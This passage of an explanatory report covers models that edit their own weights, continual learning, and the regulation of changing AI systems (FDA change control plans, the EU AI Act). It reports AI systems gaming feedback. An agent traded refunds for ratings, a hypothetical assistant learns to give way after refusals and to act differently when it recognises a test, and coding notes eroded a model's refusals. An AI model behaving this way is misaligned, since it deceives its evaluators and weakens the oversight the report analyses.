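The last column comes from 490 problems that no session had used, with eight answers to each and a limit of 16,384 tokens. The team fixed the statistical test in advance. Session 8's edit raised accuracy from 57.2 to 63.8 per cent, while the share of answers that ran out of tokens fell from 33.6 to 26.1 per cent. The model therefore seems to have gained mostly by finishing more of its answers. A higher token limit might have produced some of this improvement.

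The order of the eight sessions was arbitrary, and the final check compared each edit with the original model, not with the one in use. The paper presents the sessions as a steady climb because each submitted edit replaced the previous one and accuracy rose from 57.8 to 61.3 to 63.8 per cent. But if sessions 1 and 8 had swapped places, the same three edits would have taken accuracy from 63.8 down to 61.3 and then 57.8. Fan and colleagues leave it to future work to have an edited model edit itself again, which would show whether such gains can build on one another.

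The final check also poorly predicted how much an edit would help on new problems. Sessions 1 and 8 got the same result on the check, but one session's edit had almost no effect and the other's gave the largest gain of all. The check had a standard error of 1.2 points and cut answers off at 4,096 tokens, which may explain part of the difference.

### A damaged copy and three smaller models

In another experiment, Fan and colleagues damaged a copy of the model by overwriting eight rows of one matrix with random numbers, spread 200 times as widely as the matrix's usual values. The damaged copy solved none of 200 new problems. They gave the undamaged model this copy and told it only that some values were corrupt. The undamaged model compared the largest weight with the median weight in each matrix it examined, and found a ratio of 1,397 in the damaged matrix and at most 162 in the others. It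 then capped the extreme weights in that matrix and in 19 others, because it had wrongly concluded that the damage was widespread.

The repaired copy solved 33 per cent of the problems, compared with 58.5 per cent for the original model. It would have solved 55 per cent if the model had diagnosed the fault correctly and capped only the damaged matrix. Still, the repair addressed the real cause of the failure. The model had tested it only on written mathematics, but it also raised the copy's accuracy on six sets of image problems from 7.3 to 70.2 per cent, compared with 84.3 per cent for the original. However, the fault was easy to spot, because noise 20 or 60 times the usual spread had barely affected the model and the team had to use more conspicuous damage.

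Smaller models from the same family failed at both tasks. When asked to improve itself, the 2-billion-weight model never made an edit, and about 90 per cent of its code did not run. The 4-billion model mostly guessed, at first by adding random noise to its weights. Its edited copy solved nothing in any of 17 tests, but the model kept adding edits and withdrew them only at the end. The 9-billion model submitted an edit that cut its accuracy from 47.5 per cent to zero.

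Fan and colleagues conclude that a model's ability to rewrite itself emerges with scale. The evidence is weak, because each smaller model had only one session on its own weights. With the same limit of 16,384 tokens per answer, the 27-billion-parameter model also found no edit worth keeping. It succeeded in sessions with shorter answers, where it had time for many more tests.

### Weights that update as the model reads

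Titans, a design that Google researchers published at the end of 2024, has a part whose weights change while the model is reading. *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, an essay from early 2026, describes this part as a small extra network that serves as long-term memory. Incoming text produces keys and values, and the memory network tries to produce each value from its key. The further off its output is, the more surprising the text is considered to be, and the more the network's weights change. Older associations gradually fade.

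With a memory of just one weight, w, a simplified version of the rule is

w(t+1) = (1 − d) × w(t) + η × (v − w(t) × k) × k

where k is the key, v the value, d the rate of fading and η the step size. (Titans also carries over part of each update into the next.) Let d be 0.1 and η be 0.5, and suppose the text repeatedly pairs the key 1 with the value 10. Starting from 0, w goes to 5, then to 0.9 × 5 + 0.5 × 5 = 7, then to 7.8. The changes shrink as the pair becomes less surprising.

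This is a step of gradient descent, which some transformers imitate on the examples in their context. Titans actually changes the memory's weights, and the change lasts beyond the passage that caused it. The rest of the network stays frozen, and training has already determined how the memory learns and forgets. The whole model therefore still follows a fixed rule if its state includes w. An operator can reset the model by restoring the memory's starting weights.

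Hope, a later design from the same researchers, lets almost all of the network change. Some blocks update after every short stretch of text and others much less often, so the slow ones can hold lasting information. Hope also updates the parts that determine what to store and how quickly to learn. The researchers converted a Llama 3 model to use such blocks and taught it two rare languages, Manchu and Kalamang, one after the other. A model using ordinary in-context learning lost the first language when taught the second, while a version with three update rates kept it almost fully.

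So far, these designs have worked only in fairly small models. The largest Titans model had 760 million weights, the largest Hope model trained from scratch had 1.3 billion, and the converted Llama had about 8 billion.

### Overwriting facts and refusals

Training a network on new material can destroy what it learned earlier, a problem called catastrophic forgetting. O'Neill, Kirkby and colleagues (2026) measured this in *Can a Language Model Continually Learn Facts in its Weights?* using invented facts, such as that a metal called Zorvathine melts when cooled below −10 °C. They trained a small Qwen3 model on twenty facts, one at a time, and then asked it about the first nineteen. The model answered 1 per cent of the questions correctly when the training for each fact just repeated one statement in two formats, and 46 per cent when the training used 24 varied examples per fact.

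The team then varied how they taught one fact and, separately, how they taught the ten facts that followed it. How they taught the first fact made no clear difference to whether the model still knew it at the end, but using varied examples for the later facts raised retention of the first by 37.6 percentage points. A test given right after the model learned a fact therefore could not have shown how long the model would retain it, because retention depended on later training.

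A model that fails every question about a fact may still hold traces of it. O'Neill and colleagues found 54 such cases among the facts taught by repetition. Training had made a plain statement of each fact more probable, and in the median case 69 per cent of that increase remained. If a model stops answering dangerous questions after a developer trains it on new material, the developer should therefore not assume that the knowledge is gone from the weights.

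Weight updates can disrupt a model's refusals as easily as its facts, because refusals depend on the same weights as everything else the model does. Suppose a model refuses a harmful request when the sum of two weights, a and b, is above 1, and both weights start at 1. Training for a new skill moves a to −0.5, so the sum falls to 0.5 and the model stops refusing. Because the training examples contained no harmful requests, the error on them doesn't reveal the change.

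*Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?* describes a subtler way a model could stop refusing harmful requests. New learning might change how the model classifies requests, so that it no longer treats some of them as harmful. It would still have its rule against harmful requests but wouldn't apply it to these. The essay argues that much alignment research assumes frozen weights, since developers shape a model's behaviour in training and look for failures before release. It calls safety guarantees "qualitatively harder" for a function that changes its own weights than for a fixed one.

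The essay reports no experiment on refusals, and Fan and colleagues did not report whether their edits affected what the model refuses. Developers also train refusals far more thoroughly than O'Neill and colleagues trained each invented fact, so refusals may last longer. But freezing the weights does not fully protect refusals. The coding agent refused far fewer harmful requests after routine work, though only its notes had changed.

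### When a prompt is enough

Changing the weights is worth the risk only if a prompt or a memory cannot do the job. *When Does Continual Learning Require Learning* (2026) compares eight ways of updating a Qwen3 model with 8 billion weights as its tasks or the world change. Some rewrite its prompt. One, self-distillation, trains the model on new material while pulling it towards its own previous version. Another is reinforcement learning. The best method depended on the kind of change:

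| Kind of change | Rewriting the prompt | Changing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| Three unrelated tasks in a row | Fast gains, mostly lost at the next task | Self-distillation ended at or above the starting level on all three |
| Facts that changed on Wikipedia | Largest gains on new facts, but harm to unchanged ones | Reinforcement learning gained up to 6.2 points without that harm; self-distillation halved the score on unchanged facts |
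| A weak trend in company reports over several years | Worse on later years | Self-distillation reached about 62 per cent on later years, from about 50; reinforcement learning got worse |
| Chains of steps in an email program | A playbook raised success on three-step chains from 32 to 47 per cent | Fine-tuning raised a smaller model from 0 to 40 per cent |

Rewriting a prompt can evidently cause forgetting too. One method gained almost 40 points on a set of finance questions by rewriting the prompt to suit them, then lost nearly all of that gain when it rewrote the prompt for biology. In the Wikipedia test, the same method kept only what helped with the changed facts, because the score it was optimising covered only those facts. The weights did not change in either case, but the deployed system lost an ability. The case for changing the weights is weakest in the last row of the table, where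 a written playbook also helped. That comparison is uneven, because the playbook was given to a larger model and the fine-tuned model learned from a stronger model's successes.

A later study is more favourable to frozen weights. Mirtaheri, Armandpour and colleagues (2026), in *Where Should LLM Agents Adapt at Test Time?*, gave an agent 109 tasks from four settings, such as repairing one software library or querying one database. They scored it on each task before it could learn from that task. Without any adaptation, it succeeded 28.8 per cent of the time. Putting records of its earlier attempts into the context raised this to 49.4 per cent, and adding reinforcement learning, which changes the weights, raised it to 51.6 per cent. About nine-tenths of the total gain therefore needed no change to the weights.

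The two studies are compatible, because the agent's tasks within each setting had much in common. An attempt at one database query helps with the next, whereas a lesson about finance is little help in biology. Mirtaheri and colleagues also kept the old attempts unedited, so no information was lost through rewriting. The weight updates still helped, because reinforcement learning partly corrected a problem that arose when the agent had old attempts in its context. It often skipped inspecting the current task and checking its work.

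### Personal weights and commercial products

By December 2026, commercial products had made little use of models that update their weights while they work. At the start of the year no frontier model could do this, according to *Are We in a Continual Learning Overhang?*, and in November Fan and colleagues still described a language model as trained once, frozen and deployed. Jeff Dean, Google's chief scientist, had mentioned Titans as an idea that future Gemini models might use. Cursor's five-hour cycle did update the weights based on use, but it gave every user the same new checkpoint.

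Separate weights for each user would be much more expensive. A server cannot batch requests in the usual way if every user's weights differ, and the weights would take up a lot of storage. A full copy of a model with 27 billion weights takes up 54 gigabytes at two bytes per weight, so a million personal copies would need 54 million gigabytes. The essay therefore predicts that the first applications will use updates that a developer can compute offline and share among many users. It also suggests that companies might pay for checkpoints trained on their own code and documents.

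Another option, which takes less compute, is to freeze the main model and train a small add-on for each user or task, as Mirtaheri and colleagues did for their agent. The original model is also easy to restore by removing the add-on.

### Replaying a model that has changed

Experimenters can still copy, reset and rerun a model with changing weights if they keep the right records. One line is enough to record Session 8's edit, which adds 0.5 to one setting in each of 48 layers. Anyone with the original weights can apply the edit and get the same edited model, or discard it and return to the original. Fan and colleagues compare such edits to changes in a program's code, which engineers can read and undo.

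Rerunning the session that produced an edit is much less reliable. Fan and colleagues found that two answers from the same weights and seed start out alike and then diverge, as the biographies of Feynman did. A single different word could lead the model to make a different edit, or none. An operator therefore needs to record the edits themselves, not just the model's account of them. In one of the earlier sessions, the model's final message included code to withdraw its edit, but the software did not run code in final messages, so the edit stayed on the disk. Fan and colleagues counted it as withdrawn because that was the model's stated decision.

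A model like Titans keeps no list of the edits to its weights, so reproducing its current state would require its starting weights and everything it had read, in order. A small rounding difference can change the memory's weights and affect how the model handles later documents, whereas in a frozen model its effects end when the operator clears the context. Even a perfect replay covers only one reading history. If the memory updates after every 1,000 tokens, the model goes through 1,000 sets of weights while it reads a million tokens, and a safety test of the first set does not cover the others.

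A tester could instead study how the weights change. This is most promising for Titans, because its update rule is fixed and can be written down, much like the learning curves for in-context examples. In self-rewriting, the procedure V that turns old weights into new ones includes the model's own reasoning, so predicting the next θ means predicting what the model will write over dozens of turns. This is hard. The eight sessions began with identical weights and the same task, yet five left the original model unchanged and the other three each produced a different edited model.

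Self-rewriting also makes the fourth premise of the argument from frozen weights false, namely that a theory about the model leaves θ as it was. Each session began with a report on how many of the model's answers ran out of tokens, and the model used that report to find changes to θ that would let more of them finish. A published forecast of that number could also lead the model to change θ if the model read it at the start of a session. The forecast would then be wrong for the edited model, even if it was exactly right for the model before the edit.

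## Approving a model that will change

A regulator also makes a forecast when it approves a product, because it examines evidence about one version and then lets people use the product for years. Medical regulators have the most experience of approving software that may change. In the United States, the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) decides which medical devices companies may sell, including software that diagnoses disease. By June 2026 it had authorised about 1,450 devices that use AI, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FDA Regulation of AI-Enabled Devices* (2026). The FDA's rules are designed for devices that stay largely the same after approval, and a company that wants to make a significant change generally has to apply again.

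### From locked algorithms to planned changes

In April 2019 the FDA published a discussion paper on software that changes after approval. The paper called an algorithm locked if it gives the same result each time it receives the same input and does not change with use, and adaptive if it changes its behaviour through a defined learning process. Frozen language models fit neither description well. Their weights do not change, but the same prompt can produce dozens of different texts, and a stored memory can change later answers.

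The paper proposed letting a company describe future changes to a device in its original application, so that the FDA could approve them along with the device. Congress put this arrangement, called a predetermined change control plan, into law in December 2022. The FDA's *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2024) set out the three parts a plan should contain, and the FDA kept them when it reissued the guidance in August 2025.

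The 2024 guidance treats the difference between locked and adaptive software as a matter of degree. A company should state how often it expects to update the device, which can range from once a year or less, leaving the device "primarily 'locked'", to continuously as the device adapts to new data. The company should also state whether people review each change or software makes it automatically, and whether every hospital gets the same change. The FDA is willing to consider automatic changes but suggests that companies set limits on them.

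### One device and its plan

Fibresolve, which the FDA authorised in 2024, analyses chest scans to help doctors recognise idiopathic pulmonary fibrosis, a scarring of the lungs with no known cause. *Paired Validation of a Multimodal Vision-Transformer System for the Non-Invasive Diagnosis* (Tahamtani-Omran, Kalra and colleagues, 2026) describes how Imvaria, the maker of Fibresolve, updated it under a plan.

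A plan begins with a description of modifications, which lists the specific changes the company intends to make. Fibresolve's first version used only the scan. The update added a second neural network that also uses the patient's age, sex and lung capacity, and combined its result with the original network's. The device still does the same job, as the rules require.

The modification protocol then sets out how the company will collect data, retrain the model, test it and release it. Imvaria had to keep the training patients separate from the test patients and meet the same targets as for the original device. It also had to show that the new version was at most 10 percentage points worse than the old one.

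The last part is an impact assessment, which weighs the benefits and risks of the changes and explains how the company will reduce the risks. Tahamtani-Omran and colleagues describe only the other two parts, using names from the 2019 proposal. One risk is still clear, which is that some patients have no lung capacity measurement. For them, Fibresolve uses the original version.

Both versions read scans from the same 300 patients, 83 of whom had the disease. The first version identified 34 of the 83 and the second 37. Among the 217 patients without the disease, the first correctly ruled it out in 188 and the second in 191. The versions disagreed on ten patients, and these totals imply that the second was right about eight of them. Eight out of ten is too few to establish that the update is better, but the test required only evidence that it was not much worse. By that test alone, an update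 that found about four fewer of the 83 cases might still have passed.

A company that departs from its plan will probably need a new authorisation, and selling the altered device without one can be illegal. The law also guards against drift from one device to the next. Most makers of AI devices bring them to market by showing that they are equivalent to an existing device. If the existing device has a plan, the maker must compare the new device with the version from before any planned changes. The maker can use an updated version for the comparison only after the FDA has cleared that version in a later application.

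### Few plans, and little sign of continuous learning

Dabek, Bourgeois and colleagues (2026), in *Use and public reporting of predetermined change control plans*, studied the AI devices that the FDA authorised from 2023 to 2025. Eglovitch (2026) reports in *Study finds low PCCP utilization among AI-enabled devices* that only 43 of the 794 devices (5.4 per cent) had such a plan. For 72 per cent of the plans, public documents covered the list of changes, the protocol, the impact assessment and how the company would notify users.

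There appears to be no published count of devices that keep learning in use. *AEGIS*, a proposal for overseeing medical AI, describes marketed devices as "generally locked" after authorisation. Fibresolve is typical in that its maker trained and tested the new version before replacing the old one, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. So far, the plans have mostly sped up approval of the next frozen model.

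The public documents also contain little about what happens after an update. *Evaluating Transparency of Predetermined Change Control Plans in FDA-Cleared Radiology AI Devices* reviewed 34 radiology devices with plans, using data up to April 2026. The devices' public summaries mentioned neither continuous monitoring nor a fall in performance that would trigger retraining. The companies may have given the FDA such details privately, but doctors who use the devices cannot check whether they did.

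### The European Union's rules

The European Union's AI Act, which became law in 2024, defines an AI system as one that, among other things, "may exhibit adaptiveness after deployment". An explanatory passage describes adaptiveness as an ability to learn that lets the system change while in use. Because of the word "may", a system that never changes can still be an AI system under the Act.

The strictest rules for products on the market apply to high-risk systems, which include many medical devices. Before selling one, the provider must complete a conformity assessment, a check that the system meets the Act's requirements. The system needs a new assessment after a "substantial modification". Article 3(23) defines this as a change that the provider did not plan for in the original assessment and that either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's purpose. Under Article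 43(4), a system that keeps learning does not need a new assessment for changes that the provider determined in advance and recorded in the technical documentation.

This is close to the American arrangement, but *Governing medical AI under the EU AI Act* points out that the Act does not specify how precisely a provider must define the planned changes. A provider might try to plan for "improvements from new patient data", which would cover almost anything. The FDA, by contrast, asks for a limited number of specific changes that the company can test.

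Article 15 of the Act also addresses feedback loops, in which biased outputs influence later inputs. Developers of high-risk systems that keep learning must reduce this risk as far as possible. Suppose 100 patients have a lung disease and a device flags 60 of them. If doctors investigate only the flagged patients and record everyone else as healthy, the next set of training data will contain 40 sick patients labelled healthy. Retraining on that data would make the device miss more people like them.

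The Act does not settle how these clauses apply to a frozen model with a memory. They refer to systems that continue to learn, not to weights, so they could arguably cover an assistant that learns by writing notes.

The Act as adopted had most of the high-risk rules starting in August 2026, and those for AI in products such as medical devices in August 2027. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying these dates to December 2027 and August 2028 at the latest. On either timetable, the high-risk rules do not yet apply to medical devices in December 2026, so there is no record of how regulators interpret a planned change.

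### When test results expire

A plan like Fibresolve's would be hard to write for a general-purpose model. Fibresolve answers one question, and doctors can often establish the right answer later. People ask a chatbot about almost anything, and there is no agreed standard for judging many of its answers. As of June 2026, the FDA did not appear to have authorised any device that uses generative AI, according to the Congressional Research Service.

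The Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative argues that test results have a "half-life" if a model keeps learning from its users. Its example is an imaginary coding assistant, CodeBot, that passes its safety tests and then learns from users for six months. Security researchers discuss software flaws with it, so it becomes better at exploiting them. Users who object to a refusal usually have a good reason, so it learns to comply when someone objects. It may also learn to recognise tests and behave more cautiously in them. Even though nobody has attacked CodeBot, the safety report no longer describes the model in use.

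Learning systems do not always change steadily, as the idea of a half-life suggests they do. With steady change, a regulator who knew the weekly loss could set an expiry date. If a model refuses 90 per cent of harmful requests at first and this rate falls by 2 per cent of its current value each week, it will refuse 53 per cent after 26 weeks. But the customer-service agent that began giving refunds in exchange for high ratings had looked stable for 50 rounds, and an expiry date based on those rounds would have been much too late.

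That agent's weights were frozen. The Initiative says that an evaluation of a frozen model remains valid until the next version, but this does not hold for a deployed system with a growing memory.

The Initiative proposes that regulators limit how far a model may drift from its tested state and require new tests if it drifts further. Deciding how to measure drift is difficult. The distance between the old and new weights is a poor measure, because GPT-6 Astra greatly changed a small model's mathematics score by altering very few weights, and coding notes nearly halved another model's refusals without altering any weights.

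Measuring behaviour is more useful, but it takes many test prompts. Suppose a model refuses 99 per cent of harmful requests when a regulator approves it, and a measured rate below 97 per cent triggers a full retest. With 100 prompts per update, an unchanged model would fall below the limit by chance about 1.8 per cent of the time. If updates followed Cursor's five-hour cycle, there would be about 32 false alarms a year. With 1,000 prompts per update, there would be almost none. But the tests can detect changes only in the behaviour that the prompts cover.

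The Initiative also worries that a model under constant testing would learn from the tests, and so learn to pass them instead of becoming safer. A developer can partly solve this by saving a checkpoint, testing the copy with learning switched off, and keeping the results out of the training data. The model could still learn about tests from other sources.

Another proposal is to keep a detailed log of what a model learns in use, so that investigators can trace a change in behaviour. The log would need to record the order of the updates, because later training can determine whether a model keeps what it learned earlier. The Initiative also suggests keeping the parts of a model that handle safety separate from the parts that learn, or checking after each update that the internal features behind refusals are still present. If researchers had identified 50 such features, checking them could be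 quicker than testing thousands of prompts, but the tools to do this reliably do not exist yet.

### Bounded and readable updates

How quickly test results go out of date depends on the kind of updates a system allows. An update process is bounded to the degree that it limits how far the system can move from the version testers examined, and readable to the degree that people can see what the system has learned.

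A short file of notes is limited in size and fairly easy to read, unlike a system that continually adjusts all its weights with no limit on the total change.

The Fibresolve case shows that regulators can approve updates without being able to read them. The new network's weights don't contain a readable rule for diagnosing lung disease, so the plan limits what may change and requires a comparison with the old version. Readable updates can still be dangerous. The strategies that weakened the coding model's refusals were ordinary text about programming, and a reviewer could easily have approved every line.

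A developer that wants the benefits of unbounded learning could keep the learning model in-house and release frozen copies only as fast as it can test them. Users would get improvements later, but each copy would have its own test results. The developer would still have to manage the risks of using the learning model internally.

In *Position*, researchers at Google DeepMind and the Centre for the Governance of AI (Goemans, Altman and colleagues, 2026) expect continual learning to weaken any oversight that relies mainly on pre-release tests. A safe model could become unsafe if a malicious user poisons the data it learns from, or if it accidentally loses its safety training. The researchers suggest monitoring models after release, but add that much depends on how continual learning works in practice.

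### The case against freezing

These proposals treat the tested version as the safe one. Behdin, Roice and Mesbahi (2026) argue in *Position*, a paper on reinforcement learning systems, that a frozen system is not safer, because the world around it keeps changing. The system's own actions alter its surroundings, as when a recommendation system changes people's tastes. Conditions also change for reasons outside the system, people revise their goals, and situations arise that training did not cover. A frozen system then either gets worse or needs people to step in, and both carry risks.

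Their claim applies only to systems that cannot learn a perfect strategy in advance but still receive a reliable measure of success after release. A service that matches drivers to passengers has more to learn because demand changes and every match moves a driver somewhere else, whereas a program that has solved draughts is already finished learning.

Behdin and colleagues illustrate the argument with a simulated pendulum that rusts. A program has to swing a rod upright and keep it there while friction at the joint increases. In simplified form, the rod's speed changes at each step in proportion to

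push − b × speed

where b is the friction. With a push of 1.5 and a speed of 2, the rod speeds up when b is 0.1, because 1.5 − 0.2 = 1.3. When b reaches 1, the same push gives 1.5 − 2 = −0.5, and the rod slows down. The frozen program still does what it did in training, but that no longer works.

The team compared a program that never stopped learning with frozen copies of it, which were replaced every 30,000 steps during a run of 250,000 steps. The frozen copies eventually did as well as the learner when there was no rust, but fell behind when there was, even though each new copy was up to date when it started. This pattern held across 30 runs. The experiment shows that regular replacement can be too slow, but the conditions favoured learning because the friction followed a steady trend and the reward always measured exactly what the designers wanted.

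Commercial results show that frequent learning can improve a product. In 2021 Lyft, a ride-hailing company, introduced a matching system that learned from each result. Behdin and colleagues report that it brought in more than $30 million in extra revenue a year and shortened waiting times. Cursor retrained its autocomplete model, Tab, every 1.5 to 2 hours. The new model showed 21 per cent fewer suggestions, and users accepted them at a 28 per cent higher rate. Neither company's figures measure safety, and each version of Tab was frozen until its replacement arrived.

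### What the feedback measures

The two arguments partly concern different behaviours. The pendulum's reward falls as soon as rust affects its performance, so learning corrects the problem. Learning creates a problem for CodeBot because users reward it for giving way after a refusal. Whether more learning makes a system safer depends on whether its reward falls when it becomes less safe. Thumbs-up ratings did not meet this condition when they helped to make GPT-4o flatter its users. Behdin and colleagues accept that their argument does not apply when developers cannot trust the reward signal.

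They also advise developers to keep fallback policies that can take over if a learning system behaves unexpectedly. The natural choice is an already tested version, so even a system that never stops learning may need a frozen version as a backup. A language model with frozen weights can still use new information in its context, such as today's news or a new safety rule. Behdin and colleagues doubt that limited contexts can fully replace learning from reward, but the agent that Mirtaheri and colleagues tested made most of its gains without any change to its weights.

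Their warning about a changing world does expose a gap in how regulators check medical devices. Fibresolve's comparison used data from the same 300 patients for both versions, collected from 2005 to 2018. This isolates the effect of the update but cannot show whether today's patients or scanners are different. A locked device can get worse, and *AEGIS* points out that the FDA's database of adverse events cannot capture gradual decline, because such a decline is not a reportable event. In September 2025 the FDA asked for advice on how to measure AI devices' performance in real use.

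One way to close the gap is to run the old and new versions side by side on current patients. This is easier for a scan reader than for a chatbot, because both versions can read the same scan while doctors see only one result. Suppose the original version found 41 per cent of cases when the regulator approved it but finds only 35 per cent this year, while the updated version finds 39 per cent. The update raised the detection rate by 4 percentage points, and changes in the patients or equipment lowered it by 6. Someone who compared the updated version only with the approval figure would see a 2-point drop and might wrongly blame the update. Going back to the approved version would make the device worse, so the maker should keep the update and find out what changed in the hospitals.
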